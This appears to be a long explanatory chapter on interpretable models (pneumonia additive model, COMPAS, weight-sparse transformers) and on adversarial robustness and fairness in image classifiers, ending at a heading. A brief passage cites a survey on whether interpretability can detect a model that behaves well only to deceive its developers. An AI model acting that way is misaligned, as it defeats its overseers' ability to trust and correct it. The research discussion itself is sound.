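Random forests and boosted trees combine many decision trees, often hundreds, so they are accurate but very hard to read. The best additive model beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. Caruana and colleagues did not train a new neural network for the comparison. The 1990s networks had scored roughly 0.86 on the pneumonia data, about 0.02 above logistic regression, and AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that the new additive model matched the best of them.

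### One curve per feature

A generalised additive model looks up a score for each feature separately and adds the scores together:

total score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each f is a curve that the training algorithm fits to the data, and it can take any shape. Logistic regression allows only straight lines, so each extra year of age adds the same amount of risk. In the pneumonia data the age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. A doctor can check that curve against medical knowledge without looking at the other features.

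The total score converts to a probability through the same S-shaped formula that reward models use:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^−total)

The baseline score is about −2.2, or a 10 per cent risk. The patient in this example is 86, has asthma and a temperature above 41.5°C, and is average in every other respect. Caruana and colleagues report that such a fever adds a point or more to the score. The asthma score here is invented.

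| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| All other features | 0 |
| Total | −1.15 |

The estimated risk of death is 24 per cent. A doctor can change the asthma score without having to change anything else in the model. Setting it to zero brings the total to −0.85 and the risk to 30 per cent, while setting it to +0.30 brings the risk to 37 per cent.

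The effect of one feature can depend on another. Among patients without cancer, the risk of death from pneumonia rises with age, but among those with cancer the extra risk is highest for the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer cannot represent this, so the best additive model also includes terms for pairs of features, each of which people can read as a coloured grid. The algorithm first fits the single curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain. For pneumonia it kept ten pairs, making 56 terms in all.

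The algorithm builds the curves by boosting. It starts with flat curves, fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, adds a small fraction of that tree's output to one feature's curve, and repeats this many times across all the features. Microsoft's open-source version is the explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare fraud model.

The new model also learned the asthma pattern, and anyone looking at its curves could see it. It also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, receive earlier and more intensive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the curves. The heart-rate curve showed that the data had no recorded values between 40 and 120, apparently because the people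 who prepared the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Even readable curves take medical knowledge to interpret. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because they already knew it was medically wrong, and they could miss a pattern that contradicts nothing they know. Correcting the score also takes judgement, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went home and so give little indication of how high it should be.

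The right repair also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, notes that the unedited pneumonia model suits health insurers, who presumably want to predict outcomes under usual care. A hospital has to edit the model before using it to decide admissions. Caruana also advises developers to keep suspect features in the model. If they delete asthma before training, related features such as wheezing may take over part of its effect, which makes the pattern harder to find.

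An analyst could probably have found this rule in an opaque model too, by switching asthma on and off for many patients and watching the output. But the analyst has to choose what to test, and an opaque model can combine its 46 features in far more ways than anyone can try. The additive model consists entirely of its 56 terms, so a person can inspect all of it by reading them.

This advantage weakens as models grow. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor will inspect them all. Caruana and colleagues instead take one patient at a time and sort the terms by how much they contribute to that patient's prediction. For a patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of readmission, the largest contributions came from past hospital stays, 40 in total and 19 in the last year. A doctor can judge that prediction easily, but a dangerous rule affecting a few other patients could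 go unnoticed among the thousands of terms.

### Rudin's argument against opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) draws on cases like this to argue that where decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build interpretable models and stop relying on post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. She considers it a myth that accurate models must be opaque, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income).

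Rudin first objects that post-hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the model they explain. If an explanation matched the opaque model on every input, nobody would need the opaque model. In practice the two sometimes disagree, and a user who sees an explanation with 90 per cent fidelity cannot tell whether this case is among the other 10 per cent. Even an explanation that agreed with the model on every output could mislead, because it might rely on different variables. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record will produce results that correlate with race in the American data Rudin discusses. A separate explanation could reproduce many of those results using race, although the model never used it.

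Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its exact formula is secret. Rudin compares it with a model that fits in four lines:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest
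- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of both kinds of error. The short model is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

An algorithm called CORELS found those rules by searching for the list that minimises

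share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty added to the error rate for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a three-rule list that misclassifies 34 per cent of cases scores 0.37, and a ten-rule list that misclassifies 32 per cent scores 0.42. The algorithm chooses the shorter list because its score is lower. An extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

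COMPAS is a weaker test of Rudin's thesis than it looks, because experts designed it by hand and she acknowledges that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a simple model can match a secret one, which is a good reason to question what courts are paying for, but not that a simple model can match a neural network. For that, Rudin cites other work in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

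Credit scoring allows a more direct comparison of interpretable and opaque models. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and opaque entries. Her work on New York's electricity grid suggests that readability can raise accuracy. Different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset, but readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

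Rudin also offers a reason to expect good interpretable models in many fields. She considers all the models whose accuracy is close to that of the best one, which she calls the Rashomon set:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. When data are limited or noisy, many quite different models can fall within it. The larger and more varied this set of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This reasoning is plausible for predicting rearrest, where much depends on events that no database records. But it doesn't guarantee a readable model, and there may be none in the set when the signal is strong and complicated.

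She suggests two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule seems hard to oppose. Developers would have to do some extra work, but they would measure the trade-off for the task at hand instead of relying on a general belief about it. The rule might also change incentives, since a company can charge for a secret formula with 130 inputs much more easily than for four lines of text.

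### Tests on schools and housing

Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* takes nearly the opposite view from Rudin. It argues that larger and more complex models generally perform better, and that in complex areas of policy, machine learning will often be more useful the more opaque it is. In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both positions on two public datasets in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They used 1,044 records of Portuguese secondary-school students to predict who would fail, and 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect.

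Bell and colleagues trained three opaque and four interpretable types of model. The best opaque and the best interpretable model were less than one percentage point apart in overall accuracy on both problems. Because a school can tutor only some of its students and assessors can visit only some houses, they also measured precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, among the quarter of cases with the highest scores.

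| Task | Best opaque model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, overall accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, overall accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 85% | 78% |

For every 1,000 houses that each model flagged within that quarter, the opaque model would be correct on about 70 more. Overall accuracy does not show this difference because it gives equal weight to the many houses that no assessor would visit. Researchers have put similar choices between accuracy and explanation to citizens' juries. The interpretable models that Bell and colleagues tested were decision trees and linear models. An additive model with curves might have narrowed the gap.

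They also questioned whether interpretable models are easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model, with a description of the system. Some of the opaque models came with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The participants predicted the model's output for a given student or house, and then named the feature that they thought affected it most.

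On average, participants did about equally well with both kinds of model, but they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree named the feature at the top or at one of the ends as the most important, even though the instructions showed otherwise. Bell and colleagues conclude that people may understand what a system does without understanding how it works, as with a television.

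This is good evidence that a diagram does not help everyone who sees it. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, because participants spent only about ten minutes on the study and were not asked to find a dangerous pattern, which was the task that mattered for pneumonia. A person could predict the pneumonia model's output perfectly, including the low risk it assigns to asthmatic patients, without noticing the error. Readability is most useful to specialists who examine a model before anyone uses it, and a fair test would measure how many planted errors they find.

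### Images and language

Most of this evidence comes from tabular data. In a photograph, the brightness of the 5,000th pixel has no fixed meaning, so a reader would learn nothing from a curve for that pixel, and the curve would predict very little. Language poses a similar problem, because the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. An additive model needs meaningful features, and much of a neural network's processing of images and text consists of constructing them.

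Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes building interpretability into the network. She describes a bird classifier that learns typical parts of each species from its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It scores how closely each part of a new photograph resembles those examples and chooses the species with the highest weighted total. The examples are part of the calculation, so this is not a post-hoc explanation. The classifier was about as accurate as the original network.

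The result is only partly readable. A person can see that the network matched one head with another, but an ordinary neural network still computes the resemblance, so nobody can easily tell whether the match depended on the beak or the lighting. Rudin's examples also do not cover language, where the closest test of her idea came seven years later, from OpenAI.

### Language models with most connections removed

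In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models readable by removing most of their internal connections. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by passing numbers through many layers of simple units called neurons. A weight sets how strongly one neuron affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from thousands of others and one concept may be spread across many neurons.

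The researchers trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. They started with a dense model and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many places.

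To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model had to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. A circuit passed if its loss was at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They considered a model more readable if its circuits had fewer connections.

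Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed, which suggests that the model relied on them for those tasks.

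The best evidence that the researchers understood a circuit was that they predicted when it would fail. In another task, the model had to decide whether it was closing a single list or a list nested inside another. The circuit estimated the nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model failed on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. As with asthma in the pneumonia model, reading one model exposed a weakness that an opaque model probably shared.

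Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, so sparsity alone does not avoid the trade-off. When the researchers made the model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it had more places to put its connections, and both prediction and readability improved. Larger models moved the whole Pareto frontier outwards. The researchers had not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

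Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $100 million and $1 billion at the same price for computation. Better software could reduce this, but part of the problem is the hardware. AI chips are efficient at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for block multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

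The 16-fold improvement at "comparable loss" therefore depends on letting the cost rise to keep accuracy constant. A company with a fixed budget would instead get a far less capable model, and Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They propose more limited uses, such as building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and looking for the same circuits in dense models. They also propose training a sparse model alongside a dense one to imitate its internal workings on a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

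Their reply to the claim that language is different is thus incomplete. They showed that a language model can have parts that people understand in detail, but the pneumonia model is readable as a whole. The language tasks were also tiny, and they chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because these seemed simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret.

### How much of a sparse model people can read

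In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim estimated how far that readability extends. They sampled individual nonzero weights and asked whether a short rule could describe when each one matters. They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

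To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400, removing the weight raises it to 2.3404, and restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers it to 2.3401. Recovery is then 75 per cent, the minimum for a pass. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25 per cent, and the rule could apply to at most half of the text. These conditions exclude rules so broad that they would succeed for any weight. The researchers then checked the rules on one new sample of text and later on ten more.

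| Model | Passed one check on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| A second sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense counterpart of the second model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, since the share of weights with reliable descriptions was about six times higher in the second sparse model than in its dense counterpart. Yet 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable description. The true share of understandable weights may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby text and not to its meaning. Changing the language model that writes the rules also moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe when a weight matters without explaining what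 it does.

The circuits may also fail to represent what the model really computes. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post by Drori, raises this doubt, and it is also the source of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's second pair of models. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. They tested circuits by freezing the other units at their average values, whereas a stricter test would let those units vary as they do in normal use. In early experiments, the stricter test was much harder for circuits to pass. A tidy circuit that works only when the rest of the model is frozen may omit something important, as a post-hoc explanation can.

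In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list weight-sparse training among several ways to design interpretable networks. They say it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internal workings can deal with failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. They also warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. That risk is greater for a sparse language model than for the pneumonia model, because a hospital can inspect all 56 of the pneumonia model's terms before using it on patients, while a language model's developer has to decide how much to infer from the few circuits that someone has read.

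## Image classifiers trained to resist attack

An image classifier is a model that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "ship". Nobody can read how it works as a hospital can read the pneumonia model, so developers who want it to withstand attack train it on images altered to fool it. This training lowers accuracy, much more for some classes than for others, and efforts to make a model fairer can weaken its resistance to attack.

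### Training on the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for the model settings, θ, that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training uses the worst-case loss on each image instead, where δ is the attacker's change:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε ]

This is a minimax problem. An imagined attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimize that maximum.

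The training program has to search for a damaging δ, using a method called projected gradient descent. For each pixel, it calculates whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the damaging direction, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the altered image. The adjusted model has different weak points, so the search has to start again.

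Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets an attacker change each value by up to 8, which people rarely notice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that searching for attacks in the usual ten steps makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

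*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect of adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary model classified 93.8 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 43.5 per cent but lowered it on unaltered images to 83.5 per cent.

### A task where accuracy requires fragility

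That loss may be unavoidable for some tasks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for a simple artificial task. The classifier has to work out whether each example's label is +1 or −1 from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is also +1 or −1, and matches the label 95 per cent of the time. Each weak clue is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred very slightly on the label's side of zero.

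Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, with centres at +0.03 or −0.03. Each has the right sign only 51 per cent of the time. Their average is still centred 0.03 from zero, but its standard deviation is only 0.01 because the random variation mostly cancels out. The average therefore has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time, and a classifier that uses it and ignores the strong clue is almost perfect.

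An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can move each weak clue by that amount and shift the centre of their average from +0.03 to −0.03. The almost perfect classifier is then right only 0.1 per cent of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without an attack.

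A cleverer mixture of clues can't escape the problem. Out of 1,000 unaltered examples, about 50 have a misleading strong clue and helpful weak ones. In the other 950 both are helpful until the attacker reverses the weak clues. A classifier then faces the same kind of conflict in both sets, and nothing in the input shows which set an example belongs to. If it is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered examples, it makes at most ten mistakes, so it has to follow the weak clues in at least 40 of the 50 conflicts. It will then follow them in at least 80 per cent of the attacked examples too, and get no more than 190 of the 950 right. The general result, where p is the reliability of the strong clue, is

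accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

With p at 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19 per cent under attack, and one with 96 per cent can reach at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent ordinary accuracy, the limit is also 95 per cent, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong clue.

More data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself, but the training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives more than 99 per cent accuracy without an attack and less than 1 per cent under attack, while adversarial training gives 95 per cent in both cases.

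Real photographs may contain weak clues of this kind. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that attributes the trade-off to features that help predict the class but change under tiny alterations. The experiments by Tsipras and colleagues fit this explanation. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for handwritten digits. As the number of training images grew, the benefit shrank and adversarial training eventually lowered accuracy, which would be expected if the model trained without it had by then learned to use many weak clues.

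### Whether real images force the choice

Yang and colleagues replied that common image collections do not resemble the artificial task. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair of training images from different classes.

| Dataset | Usual limit on an attack | Closest pair from different classes |
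|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

After leaving out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, they found that the closest pair of images from different classes in every dataset was more than twice as far apart as an attack can move an image. A classifier with perfect accuracy and perfect robustness can therefore exist. One such classifier gives each image the class of its nearest neighbour among all possible images of each class. An attacked cat in CIFAR-10 is at most 0.031 from the original cat and at least 0.181 from anything in another class, so the classifier still returns "cat". In the artificial task, the bell curves overlap, so there is no gap between the classes and no such classifier exists.

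The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it. The rule needs images of every possible cat, and a developer has only those in the training set. A new photograph of a cat may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated this reply, saying that even if a perfect classifier exists for a dataset, the best current models may get their accuracy from fragile features.

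Yang and colleagues trace the practical trade-off to poor generalisation: robust models do much better on their training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 99.8 per cent of unaltered training images but only 83.5 per cent of unaltered test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93 and 43.5 per cent. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised one robust model's accuracy on SVHN from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent under attack and from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent on unaltered images, still below the ordinary model's 96.7 per cent.

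A classifier could probably be both accurate and robust on these images, as Yang and colleagues argue, but developers should probably still expect current methods of training for robustness to reduce accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues found.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10 and reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack, a record at the time. They used many smaller runs to derive a formula for the effect of more data and computing power, which predicts that this accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips then in use.

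They estimate that people also score only about 90 per cent on the attacked images. Some attacks change a picture so much that people no longer see the original horse or cat in it. This complicates the argument from separation, because a classifier could get a perfect score only by giving some images labels that most people would reject.

### The price in recent models

Papers on robust models usually omit the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so it is hard to tell how much less accurate the robust model is. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this missing accuracy figure for 186 robust models. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset.

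| Dataset | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet attacks could change each pixel half as much as the other attacks could. Part of each gap also comes from design rather than robustness, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. Across all the ImageNet models, the average gap was 17.9 points against the best ordinary model but 8.5 points against an ordinary model of the same design. The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6 per cent on ordinary images, and those from 2024, the newest in the benchmark, averaged 77.4 per cent.

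The trade-off also depends on how strong an attack the developer prepares for. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model with 94.2 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 82.6 per cent when attackers could change each pixel value by 2, and to 48.3 per cent when they could change it by 8. Giving unaltered images more weight in training raised accuracy on them by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy against the strongest attack by 1.6 points. In a smaller network, the same adjustment improved both.

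Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks happen. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the table gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes about 6 more mistakes per 100 ordinary images and 75 fewer per 100 attacked ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the images. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as any other, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs, so its designers may be tempted to give up robustness altogether.

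### Why cats lose more than cars

These averages hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training and compared the two versions' accuracy class by class.

| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
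| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 points | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 points | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 points | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 points | 65.7% |

The ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, so all four classes gained some protection, but cats gained the least and also lost the most accuracy. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images can't be the reason. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with another dataset, another network design and another method of defence.

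They explain the pattern with two classes that lie along a line. One is compact and easy to recognise, and the other is more spread out, so more of its members fall on the wrong side of the boundary. If the compact class has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the most accurate boundary between them is at 1.66. It misclassifies 4.8 per cent of the compact class and 12.1 per cent of the spread-out one.

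Now suppose an attacker can move any example by 0.5. Compact examples beyond 1.16 and spread-out examples below 2.16 are at risk. The compact examples are denser at 1.16 than the spread-out ones are at 2.16, so moving the boundary to the right protects more examples than it exposes. The most robust boundary, at 1.92, lowers the compact class's ordinary error to 2.8 per cent and raises the spread-out class's to 14.9 per cent. The average error hardly changes, so the wider gap isn't merely a side effect of lower overall accuracy.

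This model explains why hard classes lose more accuracy than easy ones. But it also predicts that easy classes should gain accuracy, and two of them, cars and ships, lost some. Something else must lower accuracy in every class, plausibly the loss of fragile but useful features.

### What rebalancing recovers

Xu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a program that regularly checks each class on images held back from training. If a class has an error rate well above the average, the program gives that class more weight in further training. It can also train the model on that class with larger changes to the images than the attacker will be able to make. Extra weight alone was not enough. When they put more weight on resisting attacks for the class "deer", the model resisted more attacks on deer images but misclassified more ordinary ones.

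| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy | Worst class | Average under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| With extra weight | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| With extra weight and larger changes | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Extra weight recovered about half of the ordinary accuracy that the worst class had lost, and lowered the average by half a point. The combined method improved the worst class's accuracy under attack more, but lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. On SVHN, the combined method improved all four measures, so standard adversarial training was not on the Pareto frontier there.

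Researchers have since proposed many other methods. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) lists some that adjust the strength of the training attacks for each class and others that optimise directly for the worst class. It also examines 22 robust models and finds that the problem persists. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, perhaps because the two look alike. Each class's score is a guaranteed minimum for the average size of change to an image needed to alter the model's answer. In two ImageNet models, at least one class scored zero.

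Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to protect classes less equally, but this conclusion depends on how they measure inequality. They subtract the weakest class's score from the strongest's, so a model with low scores everywhere cannot have a large gap. One of their weaker models scored 0.258 for trucks and 0.024 for dogs, a gap of 0.234. Their most robust model scored 0.654 for cars and 0.335 for cats, a larger gap of 0.319. Yet its weakest class scored about half as high as its strongest, compared with less than a tenth as high in the weaker model. Its weakest class also scored far higher than the weaker model's. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) avoids this problem by dividing the variation between classes by the average and reporting the worst class separately.

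### When fairness makes a model easier to attack

The conflict also runs the other way. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied a common way of making models fairer, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

average loss + λ × the sum, over all groups, of the gap between the group's average loss and the overall average

A larger λ brings the groups' losses closer together. In the example with two classes on a line, the error rates are equal, at 9.1 per cent, when the boundary is at 1.33. This is to the left of the most accurate boundary, whereas robustness requires moving it to the right. The next table shows the error rates when an attacker can move each example by 0.5.

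| Boundary chosen for | Position | Compact class | Spread-out class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.66 | 12.3% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Robustness | 1.92 | 7.8% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| Equal ordinary errors | 1.33 | 20.2% | 13.9% | 17.1% |

The fair boundary runs through a region with more examples, so an attacker can push more of them across it. The compact class is worse off here, whereas the under-represented group is worse off in the conflict that Cresswell describes.

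Tran and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that predicted ethnicity or age bracket from photographs of faces. As they raised λ, the differences in accuracy between groups shrank, ordinary errors increased, and images moved closer to the decision boundary. Attacks on correctly classified images then caused up to 9 per cent more errors than in the model without the penalty. This effect is modest compared with that of adversarial training on the classification of cat images.

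Capping the loss on each example could reduce the conflict between fairness and robustness. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a badly misclassified example can count four times as much as a narrowly misclassified one, so a few extreme cases in one group can shift the decision boundary a long way. With a cap, both examples count the same. In experiments, fair models trained with capped losses made fewer errors under attack.

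### From classes of image to groups of people

A classifier's accuracy can differ between the classes it predicts, such as cats and cars, without differing between demographic groups, such as men and women. It can also be equally accurate on every class and still be less accurate for women. The evidence on classes therefore applies to demographic groups only where a group resembles a hard class, for instance because its images vary more or look more like those of another group. Xu and colleagues worry that a robust face-recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they did not test one. In the main face experiment by Tran and colleagues, the classifier predicted ethnicity, so the classes and the demographic groups were the same, and they themselves call that kind of prediction task flawed.

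*FairSAM* (2025) cites earlier findings that models classify some demographic groups less robustly than others. It adds that most research concerns deliberate attacks, and much less covers ordinary problems such as degraded images.

Rivas and Frank (2026) provide a more direct test in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, although they use tabular data instead of images. They trained models on 45,222 American records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacks altered six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours. The table gives their results for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one for high earners and one for everyone else. The gap is the share of men predicted to be high earners minus the share of women.

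| Training | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial, with a fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy by less than a point. It did not widen the gap between men and women, and it kept the attack from widening that gap. Adding the fairness limit roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by about three more points, and the model still performed much better under attack than the ordinary one. For this task, a developer could therefore have a good deal of both robustness and fairness.

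Other measures are less favourable. Rivas and Frank cite Sooksatra and colleagues' earlier study of the same kind of data, in which adversarial training increased the differences in error rates between groups. In Rivas and Frank's own experiment, the adversarially trained network correctly identified male high earners 8.7 percentage points more often than female ones. Adding the fairness limit reversed the gap, so that the network identified female high earners more often, also by 8.7 points. The gaps varied by about five points between the three training runs, but on average they reversed at every attack strength the researchers tried.

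## Whether explanations are accurate for every group and stable under small changes

For large neural networks, including image classifiers, developers usually have to rely on post-hoc explanations. These explanations can describe the model well for one group and badly for another. A change too small to notice in an image can also produce a completely different explanation. Explainability can therefore conflict with both fairness and robustness, although training a model to resist attacks tends to make its explanations clearer.

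### How LIME builds an explanation

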